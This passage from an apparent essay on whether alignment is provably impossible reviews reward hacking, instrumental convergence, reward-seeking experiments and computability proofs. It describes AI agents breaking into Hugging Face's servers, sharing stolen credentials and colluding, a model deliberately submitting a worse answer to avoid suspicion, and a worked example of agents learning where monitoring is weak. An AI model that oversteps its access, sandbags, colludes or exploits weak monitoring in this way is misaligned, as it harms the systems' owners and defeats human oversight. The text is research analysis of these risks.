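If an agent can instead choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms, there is almost always a useful proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor hackable. The proxy rates some unequal policies as equally good but never reverses their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem. Each policy can be described by a list of numbers showing how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. If these lists, plotted as points, all lie on a single line, such a proxy may not exist.

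### What the theorem rules out

A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the result for stochastic policies fits it better than the exception for finite lists of policies. But the proofs assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A scorer that reads a whole transcript meets the second assumption only if the "situation" includes everything that has happened so far.

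With that reservation, the theorem shows that a developer can't choose a simple reward for a narrow task and have a guarantee that raising it never harms anything people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to one that captures human values broadly. ExploitGym illustrates this, since a reward for submitting the right flag doesn't depend on what happens to Hugging Face's servers.

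But a hackable reward doesn't have to produce an agent that hacks it. Every school exam is hackable in this sense, because a pupil who copies can get a better mark and learn less. Nobody could work out from this how many pupils cheat. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

They also think their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that does something wonderful but gets a low score. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to reach a harmful reversal or how much true value would be lost, and they would like later work to measure both.

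The result also leaves open the possibility that some reward produces good behaviour. It allows a reward equivalent to the true one, and Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function in principle makes it optimal. The difficulty is finding that function. Skalse and colleagues also suggest ways to rely less on the reward. Developers can restrict which policies an agent may adopt, stop optimising before the score and the true result diverge, or train by imitation. They can also use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy before using it.

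How often reward hacking happens is an empirical question. In one early study that Skalse and colleagues describe, researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was present in all current frontier language models. OpenAI's finding is much better evidence for premise 3 than the theorem is, although all those models were trained in broadly similar ways.

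An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, and that model, like the reward, may be only approximate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real world. On large sets of policies, exploitable models are essentially unavoidable too. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to a short list of policies does not always avoid the problem.

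The July agents' false picture of their scorer is a loose parallel. A perfect reward would not have corrected that mistake.

This extension also shows that if developers accept small errors in the ranking, there is a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan within which a sufficiently accurate model causes no larger reversal. The problem can therefore have an approximate solution even without an exact one, as with trisecting an angle, but the approximation gets harder to maintain as agents plan further ahead.

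### Making an honest stop pay

Developers can still change which behaviour earns more. Suppose that an agent has an impossible task. If it stops and honestly reports that it can't finish, it earns 0.3. If it breaks into another system to get the answer, it earns 1 when nobody detects the break-in and −2 when somebody does. With a detection probability of d, a break-in earns on average

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−2) = 1 − 3d.

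Stopping scores better than breaking in when 0.3 is greater than 1 − 3d, where d is the chance that a break-in is caught. This happens when d exceeds about 0.23, so if developers catch one break-in in four, honesty is the better policy on this task.

The threshold depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Reward for an honest stop | Reward for a detected break-in | Stopping scores better when d exceeds |
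|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

The last row describes a pass-or-fail test in which a detected cheat gets zero, the same as an honest failure. An agent taking this test never loses by trying to cheat, since even perfect detection only makes cheating score the same as failing honestly.

A reward of 0.3 for stopping creates a new problem, because the developer can't always tell which tasks are impossible. The agent will also get 0.3 for stopping on tasks that are hard but solvable. If its chance of an honest success is below 30%, it will score higher on average by giving up immediately. This illustrates Skalse's theorem on a small scale, because the developer has removed one way to score well by doing the wrong thing and added another. Giving up too early is much less harmful than a break-in, but companies that want persistent agents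 have a reason to avoid it.

The larger problem is that the calculation doesn't show why the agent stops. One agent may stop because it has no permission to enter other systems, and another because a detection rate of 0.25 makes breaking in not worth the risk. They behave identically until the second agent meets a system that it thinks is unmonitored.

An agent can learn where monitoring is weak during training, before it is deployed. Suppose the detection rate for break-ins is 0.45 on half of the training tasks and 0.05 on the other half. The average detection rate is 0.25. At that rate, an agent that always breaks in earns an average reward of 0.25, less than the roughly 0.3 earned by an agent that always stops. But an agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart can stop on the first kind and break in on the second, where a break-in earns 0.85. Its average reward is about 0.58, almost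 double that of the agent that always stops. Training can therefore reward an agent for learning where monitoring is weak, even when the monitoring looks adequate on average.

The example shows that an agent with a bad motive can still get a good score, so a developer can't tell from the score whether the agent's motive is good. It does not show that good motives are impossible to train, because the developer can respond by detecting break-ins on every kind of task.

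### Means that suit almost any goal

The other possible universal mechanism doesn't depend on a flawed score. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. A chess-playing machine, for example, would play better with more computing power, and it can't win if somebody switches it off. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not feelings or instincts.

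The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these goals resembles Omohundro's and includes self-preservation, better technology and resources.

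Neither argument depends on the agent being hostile. An agent trying to cure a disease, win a game or pass an exam may benefit from more computers and from access to files it can't open. If that benefit is enough to cause break-ins, better training targets will not remove the danger, because the agent will have a reason to gain access whatever its target is.

Both statements are informal arguments, and they don't make clear what "a wide range of goals" covers. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues made the idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Roughly, they measure an agent's power in a given situation by how well it could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions. An agent that can reach many outcomes has a lot of power, because one of those outcomes is likely to be good whatever the reward function is.

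A small example shows how the proof works. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single final outcome, A. The right door leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any one of B, C or D. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. An agent that always reaches the best outcome will therefore choose the right door in three quarters of cases, although nobody has given it a preference for having options. If the hall led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99%.

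Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries. If one choice gives an agent a copy of every option that another choice gives, plus more, then the first choice is optimal under most reward functions. These symmetries are common when someone can shut the agent down, because an agent that has been switched off has only one outcome left.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

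The main objection is that the theorem is about optimal policies for a reward function picked, in effect, at random, and developers don't pick rewards that way. In the example with the doors, six of the 24 assignments favour the left door, and a developer who wants the agent to go left can use one of those six. So although most reward functions favour more power, the one a developer chooses may not.

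Real agents are not optimal either. Training changes a model gradually and stops long before it finds the best possible policy. Training may also leave the model with habits that earned reward rather than the aim of earning reward. Turner himself has stressed this distinction, arguing that a model can act in ways that reliably earn high reward without having any internal representation of reward. Højmark and colleagues, discussed below, take up this point.

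In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed the point about optimality by extending the result to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. But the extension still counts possible settings, and a count can't show which settings training actually produces. Whether trained agents seek power depends on which ones it produces.

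The objection is weaker for people who think that developers have little control over a model's goals. If training produces goals that are only loosely related to the reward, they are effectively random from the developer's point of view, and the theorem becomes a fair guide. The theorem is nearly irrelevant if training usually produces goals close to the intended ones, so the dispute over instrumental convergence is largely about how well training works.

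In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that nobody had rigorously established the claim, made by Bostrom and others, that power-seeking could make even a slight error in the reward catastrophic.

### Whether the agents' behaviour fits

Much of what the agents did in 2026 looks like instrumental convergence. With few exceptions, they sought administrator accounts or internet access only because these might help with a task. Agents with tasks as different as completing a spreadsheet, finding a protein file and hacking a program all tried to reach the internet.

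The agents also collected access that others could use, such as the Hugging Face credentials on the message board. OpenAI reports that they developed rules for the board for sorting messages by type, addressing one another directly, sharing tools and settling conflicts when two agents were doing incompatible things. Each agent had its own target program, so a solution for one was of little use to most of the others, but nearly all of them could use the credentials and tools. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents with different goals will find the same means valuable, and much of what this group collected was useful across goals.

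Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of final goals, so hundreds of agents pursuing versions of one goal by the same means are weak evidence for it. Nearly all the agents in the July attack wanted to pass the same test. The earlier tasks with spreadsheets and protein files broaden the range of goals only a little.

Some of the behaviour also fits poorly with a general drive for power. Agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the group, although self-preservation is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Bostrom treats survival as a means to an agent's goal, so an agent may give it up when that serves the goal better. But then the goal must have been something other than success on the agent's own task. The thesis also doesn't explain why the agent that held a key to Hugging Face's machines decided not to restart or delete them.

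OpenAI's account of the message board suggests a more specific origin. During training, some agents wrote notes into shared systems to serve as external memory or to test how the systems worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that someone else was there and began to collaborate. OpenAI attributes their willingness to collaborate to its official collaboration tool, and training then reinforced using notes this way.

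Both explanations may be true. A capable agent can work out that internet access would help, and training can make it more likely to act on that. The July transcripts are not enough to separate the two explanations, because the main model was capable and had also earned reward by overstepping its limits. A better test would use an equally capable agent that had never earned reward that way. If it stayed inside its sandbox on impossible tasks, the training history would look like the more important cause.

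### Evidence that training can create the motive

Researchers have begun to measure how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader (the process that scores it) rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

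To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different large sets of invented documents, written to resemble ordinary internet text. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then compared the two copies on the same task. The more closely a model's behaviour follows the grader preferences described in its documents, the more reward-seeking it is.

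They used documents because a model might treat a strange claim in its instructions as false, or treat it as a test and do whatever the tester seemed to want.

The researchers mainly studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used copies saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Changing the description of the grader therefore shifted the late copy's rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the earlier copy.

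In 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, the model also increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that later copies of the model had just become better at learning whatever was in the documents.

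In another experiment, the researchers examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training the model on one kind of cheating had made it more responsive to graders in situations it had not been trained on.

These results are the best experimental evidence for premise 3, because they suggest that ordinary training for ability can produce the wrong kind of motive without anybody intending it. They also match the July attack fairly well. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model can be mistaken about what its grader rewards, and OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to satisfy checks that did not exist. The tendency is not confined to OpenAI's models. The paper cites Anthropic's report that its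 Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

But the results have limits. The o3 copies had received no safety training, so they are not the model customers used. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others. For example, a model might think explicitly about graders while programming but not during ordinary conversation.

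One attempt to repeat the result has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, for the tendency to develop. Still, the failure counts against the claim that any amount of reinforcement learning will create a reward-seeker. It leaves open whether a large amount will.

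### Why some tendencies spread

To know which of these claims is right, researchers need to understand why training makes a tendency more common. In December Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition. It describes quantitatively which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research aims to find the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can act on the cause and not just the behaviour.

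*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. Let z be a trait, such as how often an agent probes its surroundings, and let w be the weight that training gives an attempt. If the trait passes unchanged from one round to the next, its average changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where a bar means an average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more. A trait therefore spreads if it goes along with reward, whether or not anybody meant to reward it.

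For example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks. In 200 of them it probes systems outside its task, and 100 of these succeed. In the other 800 it keeps to its limits, and 80 succeed. If training kept only the 180 successful attempts and copied them, probing would rise from 20% of attempts to about 56% in one round. If probing succeeded only as often as keeping to the limits, it would stay at 20%. If a monitor caught nearly all of the probing and training discarded those attempts, probing would become rarer. Real training changes a model more gradually, but the direction still depends on whether probing is rewarded more often than keeping to the limits.

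*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the idea on patterns of activity inside a language model. The model learned to solve school mathematics problems and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers trained only the later layers and measured the patterns in an earlier layer, so any change had to come from selection. Whether a pattern became more or less common over 20 training steps was associated with whether it had accompanied correct answers at the start, though the size of the change varied from pattern to pattern. School mathematics is very different from hacking, but the experiment supports the basic account that a trait can spread because it accompanies success. GPT-5.1's habit of adding 1 and 1 on a calculator probably spread in a similar way.

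This account makes premise 3 conditional. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to break limits if doing so is rewarded more often than keeping to them. An agent's capability alone does not make this or any other trait spread during training. How often breaking limits is rewarded depends on the tasks, the scorer and the monitoring.

The best argument for a more general tendency is that the more varied the training, the more it favours general strategies. An agent that trains in 100 different environments could learn 100 separate tricks that each earn reward in only one of them. Or it could learn to work out how its work is scored, which helps in all 100. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simplified mathematical model to show that reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at first and still dominate after training, provided that the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is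 at the start, the more diversity it needs, and the threshold is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Varied training is also how companies produce agents that can do many kinds of work. If it favours reward-seeking, companies can't easily avoid the problem by training more narrowly, because their agents would then be able to do fewer kinds of work. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase for similar reasons. They add that the usual remedy, training on more cases where the right and wrong motives lead to different behaviour, may fail. A model with the wrong motive that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in those cases will earn full reward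 and keep that motive.

But doing what people intend also works in every environment, as long as the scorers reward it. If they always did, it would score as well as reward-seeking, and training would favor neither. The outcome would then depend on which tendency was more common at the start and which was easier to learn. Reward-seeking does better only when the scorer is wrong. OpenAI can't eliminate scoring errors, but it can make them rarer, and nobody knows how rare they would have to be to prevent reward-seeking.

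*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an idealised model in which people or procedures keep some copies of an agent and drop others, depending on how often each action earns reward in each situation. For example, a customer might give the next job to the copy that finished the last one, while a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. The same action can therefore earn reward in one situation and get a copy dropped in another. In a sandbox that rewards finishing the task in every situation, a copy is never dropped for pressing on, so an agent that has only worked in such sandboxes has had no chance to learn when to stop. This result is about a theoretical model rather than deployed agents, but it would explain why a company's most persistent agent might also be its worst at recognising a limit.

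### How much of premise 3 survives

Some parts of the mechanism are as general as premise 3 requires. Any useful proxy can in principle diverge from what people want, at least for agents that can act at random. Access and resources would help with many goals. Both facts will still be true of better models, and they matter more as agents get better at finding unintended ways to reach their goals.

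These facts describe what an agent could gain by overstepping its limits. The evidence suggests that whether it learns to do so depends on its training. An earlier model from the o3 run responded only slightly to its grader's wishes, while a later one from the same run responded very strongly. Olmo 3 showed no such change. In OpenAI's own records, probing became more common as training rewarded it. If capability alone gave every capable agent this tendency, its strength should not depend so much on what earned reward.

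A defender of premise 3 could reply that the difference is temporary, because every company that wants a highly capable agent will need long, varied training with imperfect scorers, and every such agent will eventually face the same pressure. This is plausible for the methods of 2026, and commercial competition makes it more so. But it is a prediction about how companies will train agents, and premise 3 covers every agent they could train. Nobody has shown that a highly capable agent must learn mainly from rewards for outcomes, although there is also no published example of an agent as capable as the July research model that was built without them.

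The evidence therefore best supports a narrower version of premise 3, which is that agents that companies train heavily on outcomes, with scorers that sometimes reward cheating, will tend to overstep their limits unless something counteracts the tendency. Omohundro attached the same condition to the AI drives he described in 2008. With this condition, premise 3 no longer provides most of the support for the conclusion that aligned AI is infeasible, which now depends on showing that nothing could ever counteract the tendency well enough.

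## What the impossibility proofs prove

Premise 4 is that no method can remove the tendency that led agents to break in. Trying methods one by one can't establish this, but a theorem might, just as Wantzel's proof ruled out constructions that nobody had thought of. Researchers have published many impossibility theorems about AI, several of them in 2025 and 2026. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the earlier ones in 2023 and found that some did not apply widely because they were too specific or relied on hidden assumptions. A theorem supports premise 4 only to the extent that its conditions describe agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

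### Why no checker works for every program

The best-known proofs start from the halting problem, which is to work out from a program's code and input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running it and waiting is not enough, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year may still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can solve the problem for every program and input.

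Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program would stop or run forever on a given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. The contrary program then loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about the contrary program, so no perfect checker can exist.

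Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One such property is never entering a system without permission.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard short proof. Suppose a program Q has the property and a program that runs forever without producing output lacks it. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w with its output hidden and then, if M stops, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if M stops on w and lacks it otherwise, so anyone who could always check for the property could solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever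 has the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a program, HaltHarm, that runs any program T on an input I and then harms people. It does so exactly when T stops, so a procedure that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem. They define containment as stopping a superintelligent machine from acting whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. This requires predicting harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

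The proof assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one operation that harms people. It also requires the machine to use that operation whenever its input calls for it. A machine that always refused the instruction "run this program, then harm people" would harm nobody, so a checker should answer "no harm" for every input. The theorem allows such a machine to exist, but rules out a checker that could recognise every such machine without ever making a mistake.

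The definition of containment is also strict in requiring the guard to allow every harmless program. A guard that blocks every doubtful program never allows a harmful one, but it also blocks many harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that the programs are safe. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a missile launch, but people use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that it won't. The researchers say it is "not obvious" whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence, and computability theory cannot settle the question. They think the theory does rule out using one AI to guarantee that another poses no risk of catastrophe.

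### Proving one program safe

People can often prove things about a particular program even though no procedure works for all programs. A program that reads a number, doubles it, prints the result and stops will never open a safe, and anyone can confirm this from its few lines of code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that is almost as short but much harder to judge. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

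A developer who can't check an arbitrary agent may still be able to build one with a known property. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can produce a large number whose factors they know by multiplying two primes together.

Alfonseca and colleagues used another puzzle to show how hard containment would be. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. Machines with six states are far harder, and some of them depend on unsolved problems about numbers. Nobody could have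 predicted which cases people would solve just from knowing that no general method exists.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is more informative than the statement that safety is undecidable. It concerns a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may read the code and take as long as necessary, but every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The question is whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks a rule and for every program that keeps it.

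| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about as long as T steps |

Watching a program run can show that it has opened the safe, but for some programs that never open it, no amount of watching can prove that they never will. Adding more rules for identifying such programs doesn't solve the problem, because any error-free set of rules misses some program that never opens the safe and is about as long as the rules themselves. Whether a program opens the safe within a set time can always be determined, but for some programs, a checker that is always right has to do nearly as much work as running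 the program for that whole time.

Pérez-Acle cautions that the theorems concern the worst case and do not give a probability that a deployed agent will cause harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs written to defeat the checker and seldom from typical ones. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program. It only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it can decide either way on the doubtful ones.

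Engineers have been proving particular programs correct for decades, including some that schedule trains. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends the approach to software built around language models by attaching machine-checked guarantees to particular parts. One guarantee covers how much edits to a text change its numerical representation. It is never wrong when its central condition holds, but the condition held for only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries, which are designed to make the system fail, compared with 98 to 100% of long paragraphs.

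### Agents that are certain to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They argue that developers should therefore build models whose alignment follows from their design, instead of trying to align arbitrary models after training. If a developer starts with components that provably have the right property, and combines them only by operations that provably preserve it, every resulting system will have it too. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro, who proposed the "basic AI drives", similarly argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI.

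The simplest design that Melo and colleagues describe combines a model that is certain to stop running with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a harmless substitute. The system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, and nobody has to understand the model to prove this.

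In their proof, Melo and colleagues assume that somebody can write a judge, a program that captures what people want, and they call this the main practical difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also approve a series of harmless-looking steps that together amount to a break-in. OpenAI's agents began with steps like installing a package and leaving a file in a shared store, which are ordinary for a programming agent.

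Agents bring a further difficulty because they run a model in a loop, which may continue indefinitely even if each call to the model is certain to stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward with a time penalty that grows until it outweighs the value of any result. The counter guarantees that the system stops, but the penalty does so only if the agent actually pursues that reward, which is part of what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

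Melo and colleagues write that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable. This also requires a limit on the inputs. Consider a version of the Goldbach program that takes one even number, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, opens the safe if it isn't, and stops. It stops on every input, but deciding whether it is safe on all of them would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. If inputs have a maximum length, someone could in principle try them all, though not in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has about 10^5,100 possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80, or about 10^24, as an example of a manageable number of cases.

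They also point out that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned, because knowing that a machine will stop only makes it possible to ask whether it behaves well. In the July attack, for example, the agents took over several of Hugging Face's server clusters within a day, so a guarantee that every agent would stop within a week would have made no difference.

### Checks that are possible but slow

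Limits on time and input size remove undecidability, but the remaining check often takes too much computation to run. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects many results of this kind. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that the work required by every known method can increase extremely fast as the network grows. A 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal extends this to alignment. It shows that deciding whether a network that processes its input in a single pass has a given alignment property on every input is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem. For systems that can run any program, the same question is undecidable.

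Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and do not make every system or property hard to verify. Despite its title, the paper argues that alignment is unsolvable only in the sense that developers can't have a reliable guarantee across open-ended conditions. Großmann writes that they can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Großmann adds that approximate alignment may not be good enough either, because rare failures add up over millions of uses and can spread from one system to another.

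*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five mathematical barriers, describes each as enough to make alignment impossible, and calls them together "an airtight case". It answers the objection that nobody needs perfect safety by arguing that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety also applies to a standard that allows a small rate of error. Großmann describes the paper's contribution more modestly, as identifying settings where verifying that a flexible enough system meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. In such settings, a single bad example quickly shows that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that no bad example exists.

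The extension to small errors can't hold for every useful standard. If an agent completes a run of tests without a breach, the rule of three puts an upper bound on its breach rate, however complicated the agent is, provided the tests are an independent sample of the situations it will face in use. Calculating the exact rate or finding the worst possible input may still be extremely hard, but sampling requires neither if we accept a small chance of being wrong. The bound also depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that is much easier to dispute than the arithmetic.

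Filters also have limits. Großmann describes work by Sarah Ball, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their result shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary models are like this. In July, OpenAI had switched its filters off and the agents discussed the attack in readable messages, so they did not use cryptography to defeat a filter.

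Another limit applies to training that makes bad outputs rare but never reduces their probability to zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies systems that combine such training with filters that have limited computing power. Großmann writes that Wolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that, within their mathematical framework, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour whose probability isn't zero. Such training therefore can't guarantee that nobody will find that prompt. But the developer can still use software outside the model to block a harmful action, whatever the model outputs.

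The difficulty of alignment can also depend on how much people ask for. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* estimates how much communication it takes to settle on an objective. The amount grows with the number of distinct situations the objective might depend on, and it can grow exponentially when agents have limited computing power and memory and their messages contain errors. The paper also offers formal guarantees for corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Together, these results suggest giving up on teaching an agent everything people value and aiming for a smaller set of properties that people can state and prove.

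### Whether incompleteness makes misalignment inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI, which is a stronger claim than that people can't check alignment. The group, which includes the computer scientist Hector Zenil, explained its reasoning in an earlier version, *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025).

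One impossibility argument starts from the claim that a general AI must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such a system will come across true statements that it can't prove. It will then have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. Any second system that supervises it will also be incomplete, so no finite stack of supervisors can guarantee alignment.

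One proof is a version of the halting argument. An agent could secretly simulate a program and keep changing its answers until the program stops, which may never happen. No procedure can tell for every agent whether its answers will settle, because that procedure would solve the halting problem.

This reduction is sound, but it proves that whether an agent's outputs settle is undecidable, which is a different question from whether the agent is aligned. An agent could settle into stealing passwords every time, and another could vary its answers forever without giving a harmful one. Even if settling and alignment were the same thing, it wouldn't follow that every agent is misaligned. Many programs stop, even though no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

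The step from Gödel's theorem has a similar gap. An agent that can't prove some truth about numbers may still never use a stolen password, unless its decision about the password depends on that truth. Computational universality doesn't establish that connection either. A program that can simulate any other program, but can only display the result, is universal and also provably unable to open a safe by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact when they assume that running T can't harm anybody because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.

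*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) also proves theorems in the style of Gödel's, which show that for any checker there are truths it can't verify. It adds that this limits AI in much the same way as it limits humans. Incompleteness has never prevented people from being honest, so an argument that it prevents machines from being honest needs a further premise.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard full alignment as impossible, so they recommend "managed misalignment", in which many agents with different objectives keep one another in check. If the agents are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. But a break-in requires only one harmful agent. If ten agents each have an independent 1% chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that all ten do is 10^-20, while the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. The proposal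 may help against a single AI that tries to take control of everything, if the others can stop it, but it does much less to prevent break-ins.

They also argue that the same impossibility prevents AIs from aligning fully with one another, so people will always be able to find AI allies. But in July, hundreds of agents cooperated well enough to break into a company, although no procedure could have proved in advance that they would. This shows that undecidability doesn't prevent collusion. The agents were copies of only two models, however, so the attack doesn't test what a diverse population would do.

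In their experiments, language models held ten debates on ethical questions such as euthanasia, universal basic income and whether saving other species would justify radical changes to human civilisation. In one set, a human expert tried to unsettle commercial models, including ChatGPT, with provocative arguments. In the other, two openly available models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to play this role against other open models. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments for tone, topic and signs that a model had changed its position.

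The commercial models stayed positive in tone, kept to a small range of ideas and rarely changed position. The open models covered more than 12 clusters of ideas and often changed position, mostly under the influence of the two disruptive models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see this variety as a source of resilience.

The experiments measured how opinions changed, not whether any group of agents prevented harm. They also varied two things at once, since a person disrupted the commercial models while AI models disrupted the open ones. It's also odd to count openness to persuasion as a safety feature, because in July an agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. These problems don't affect the impossibility claim, which the experiments didn't test either.

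### What a record of good behaviour can prove

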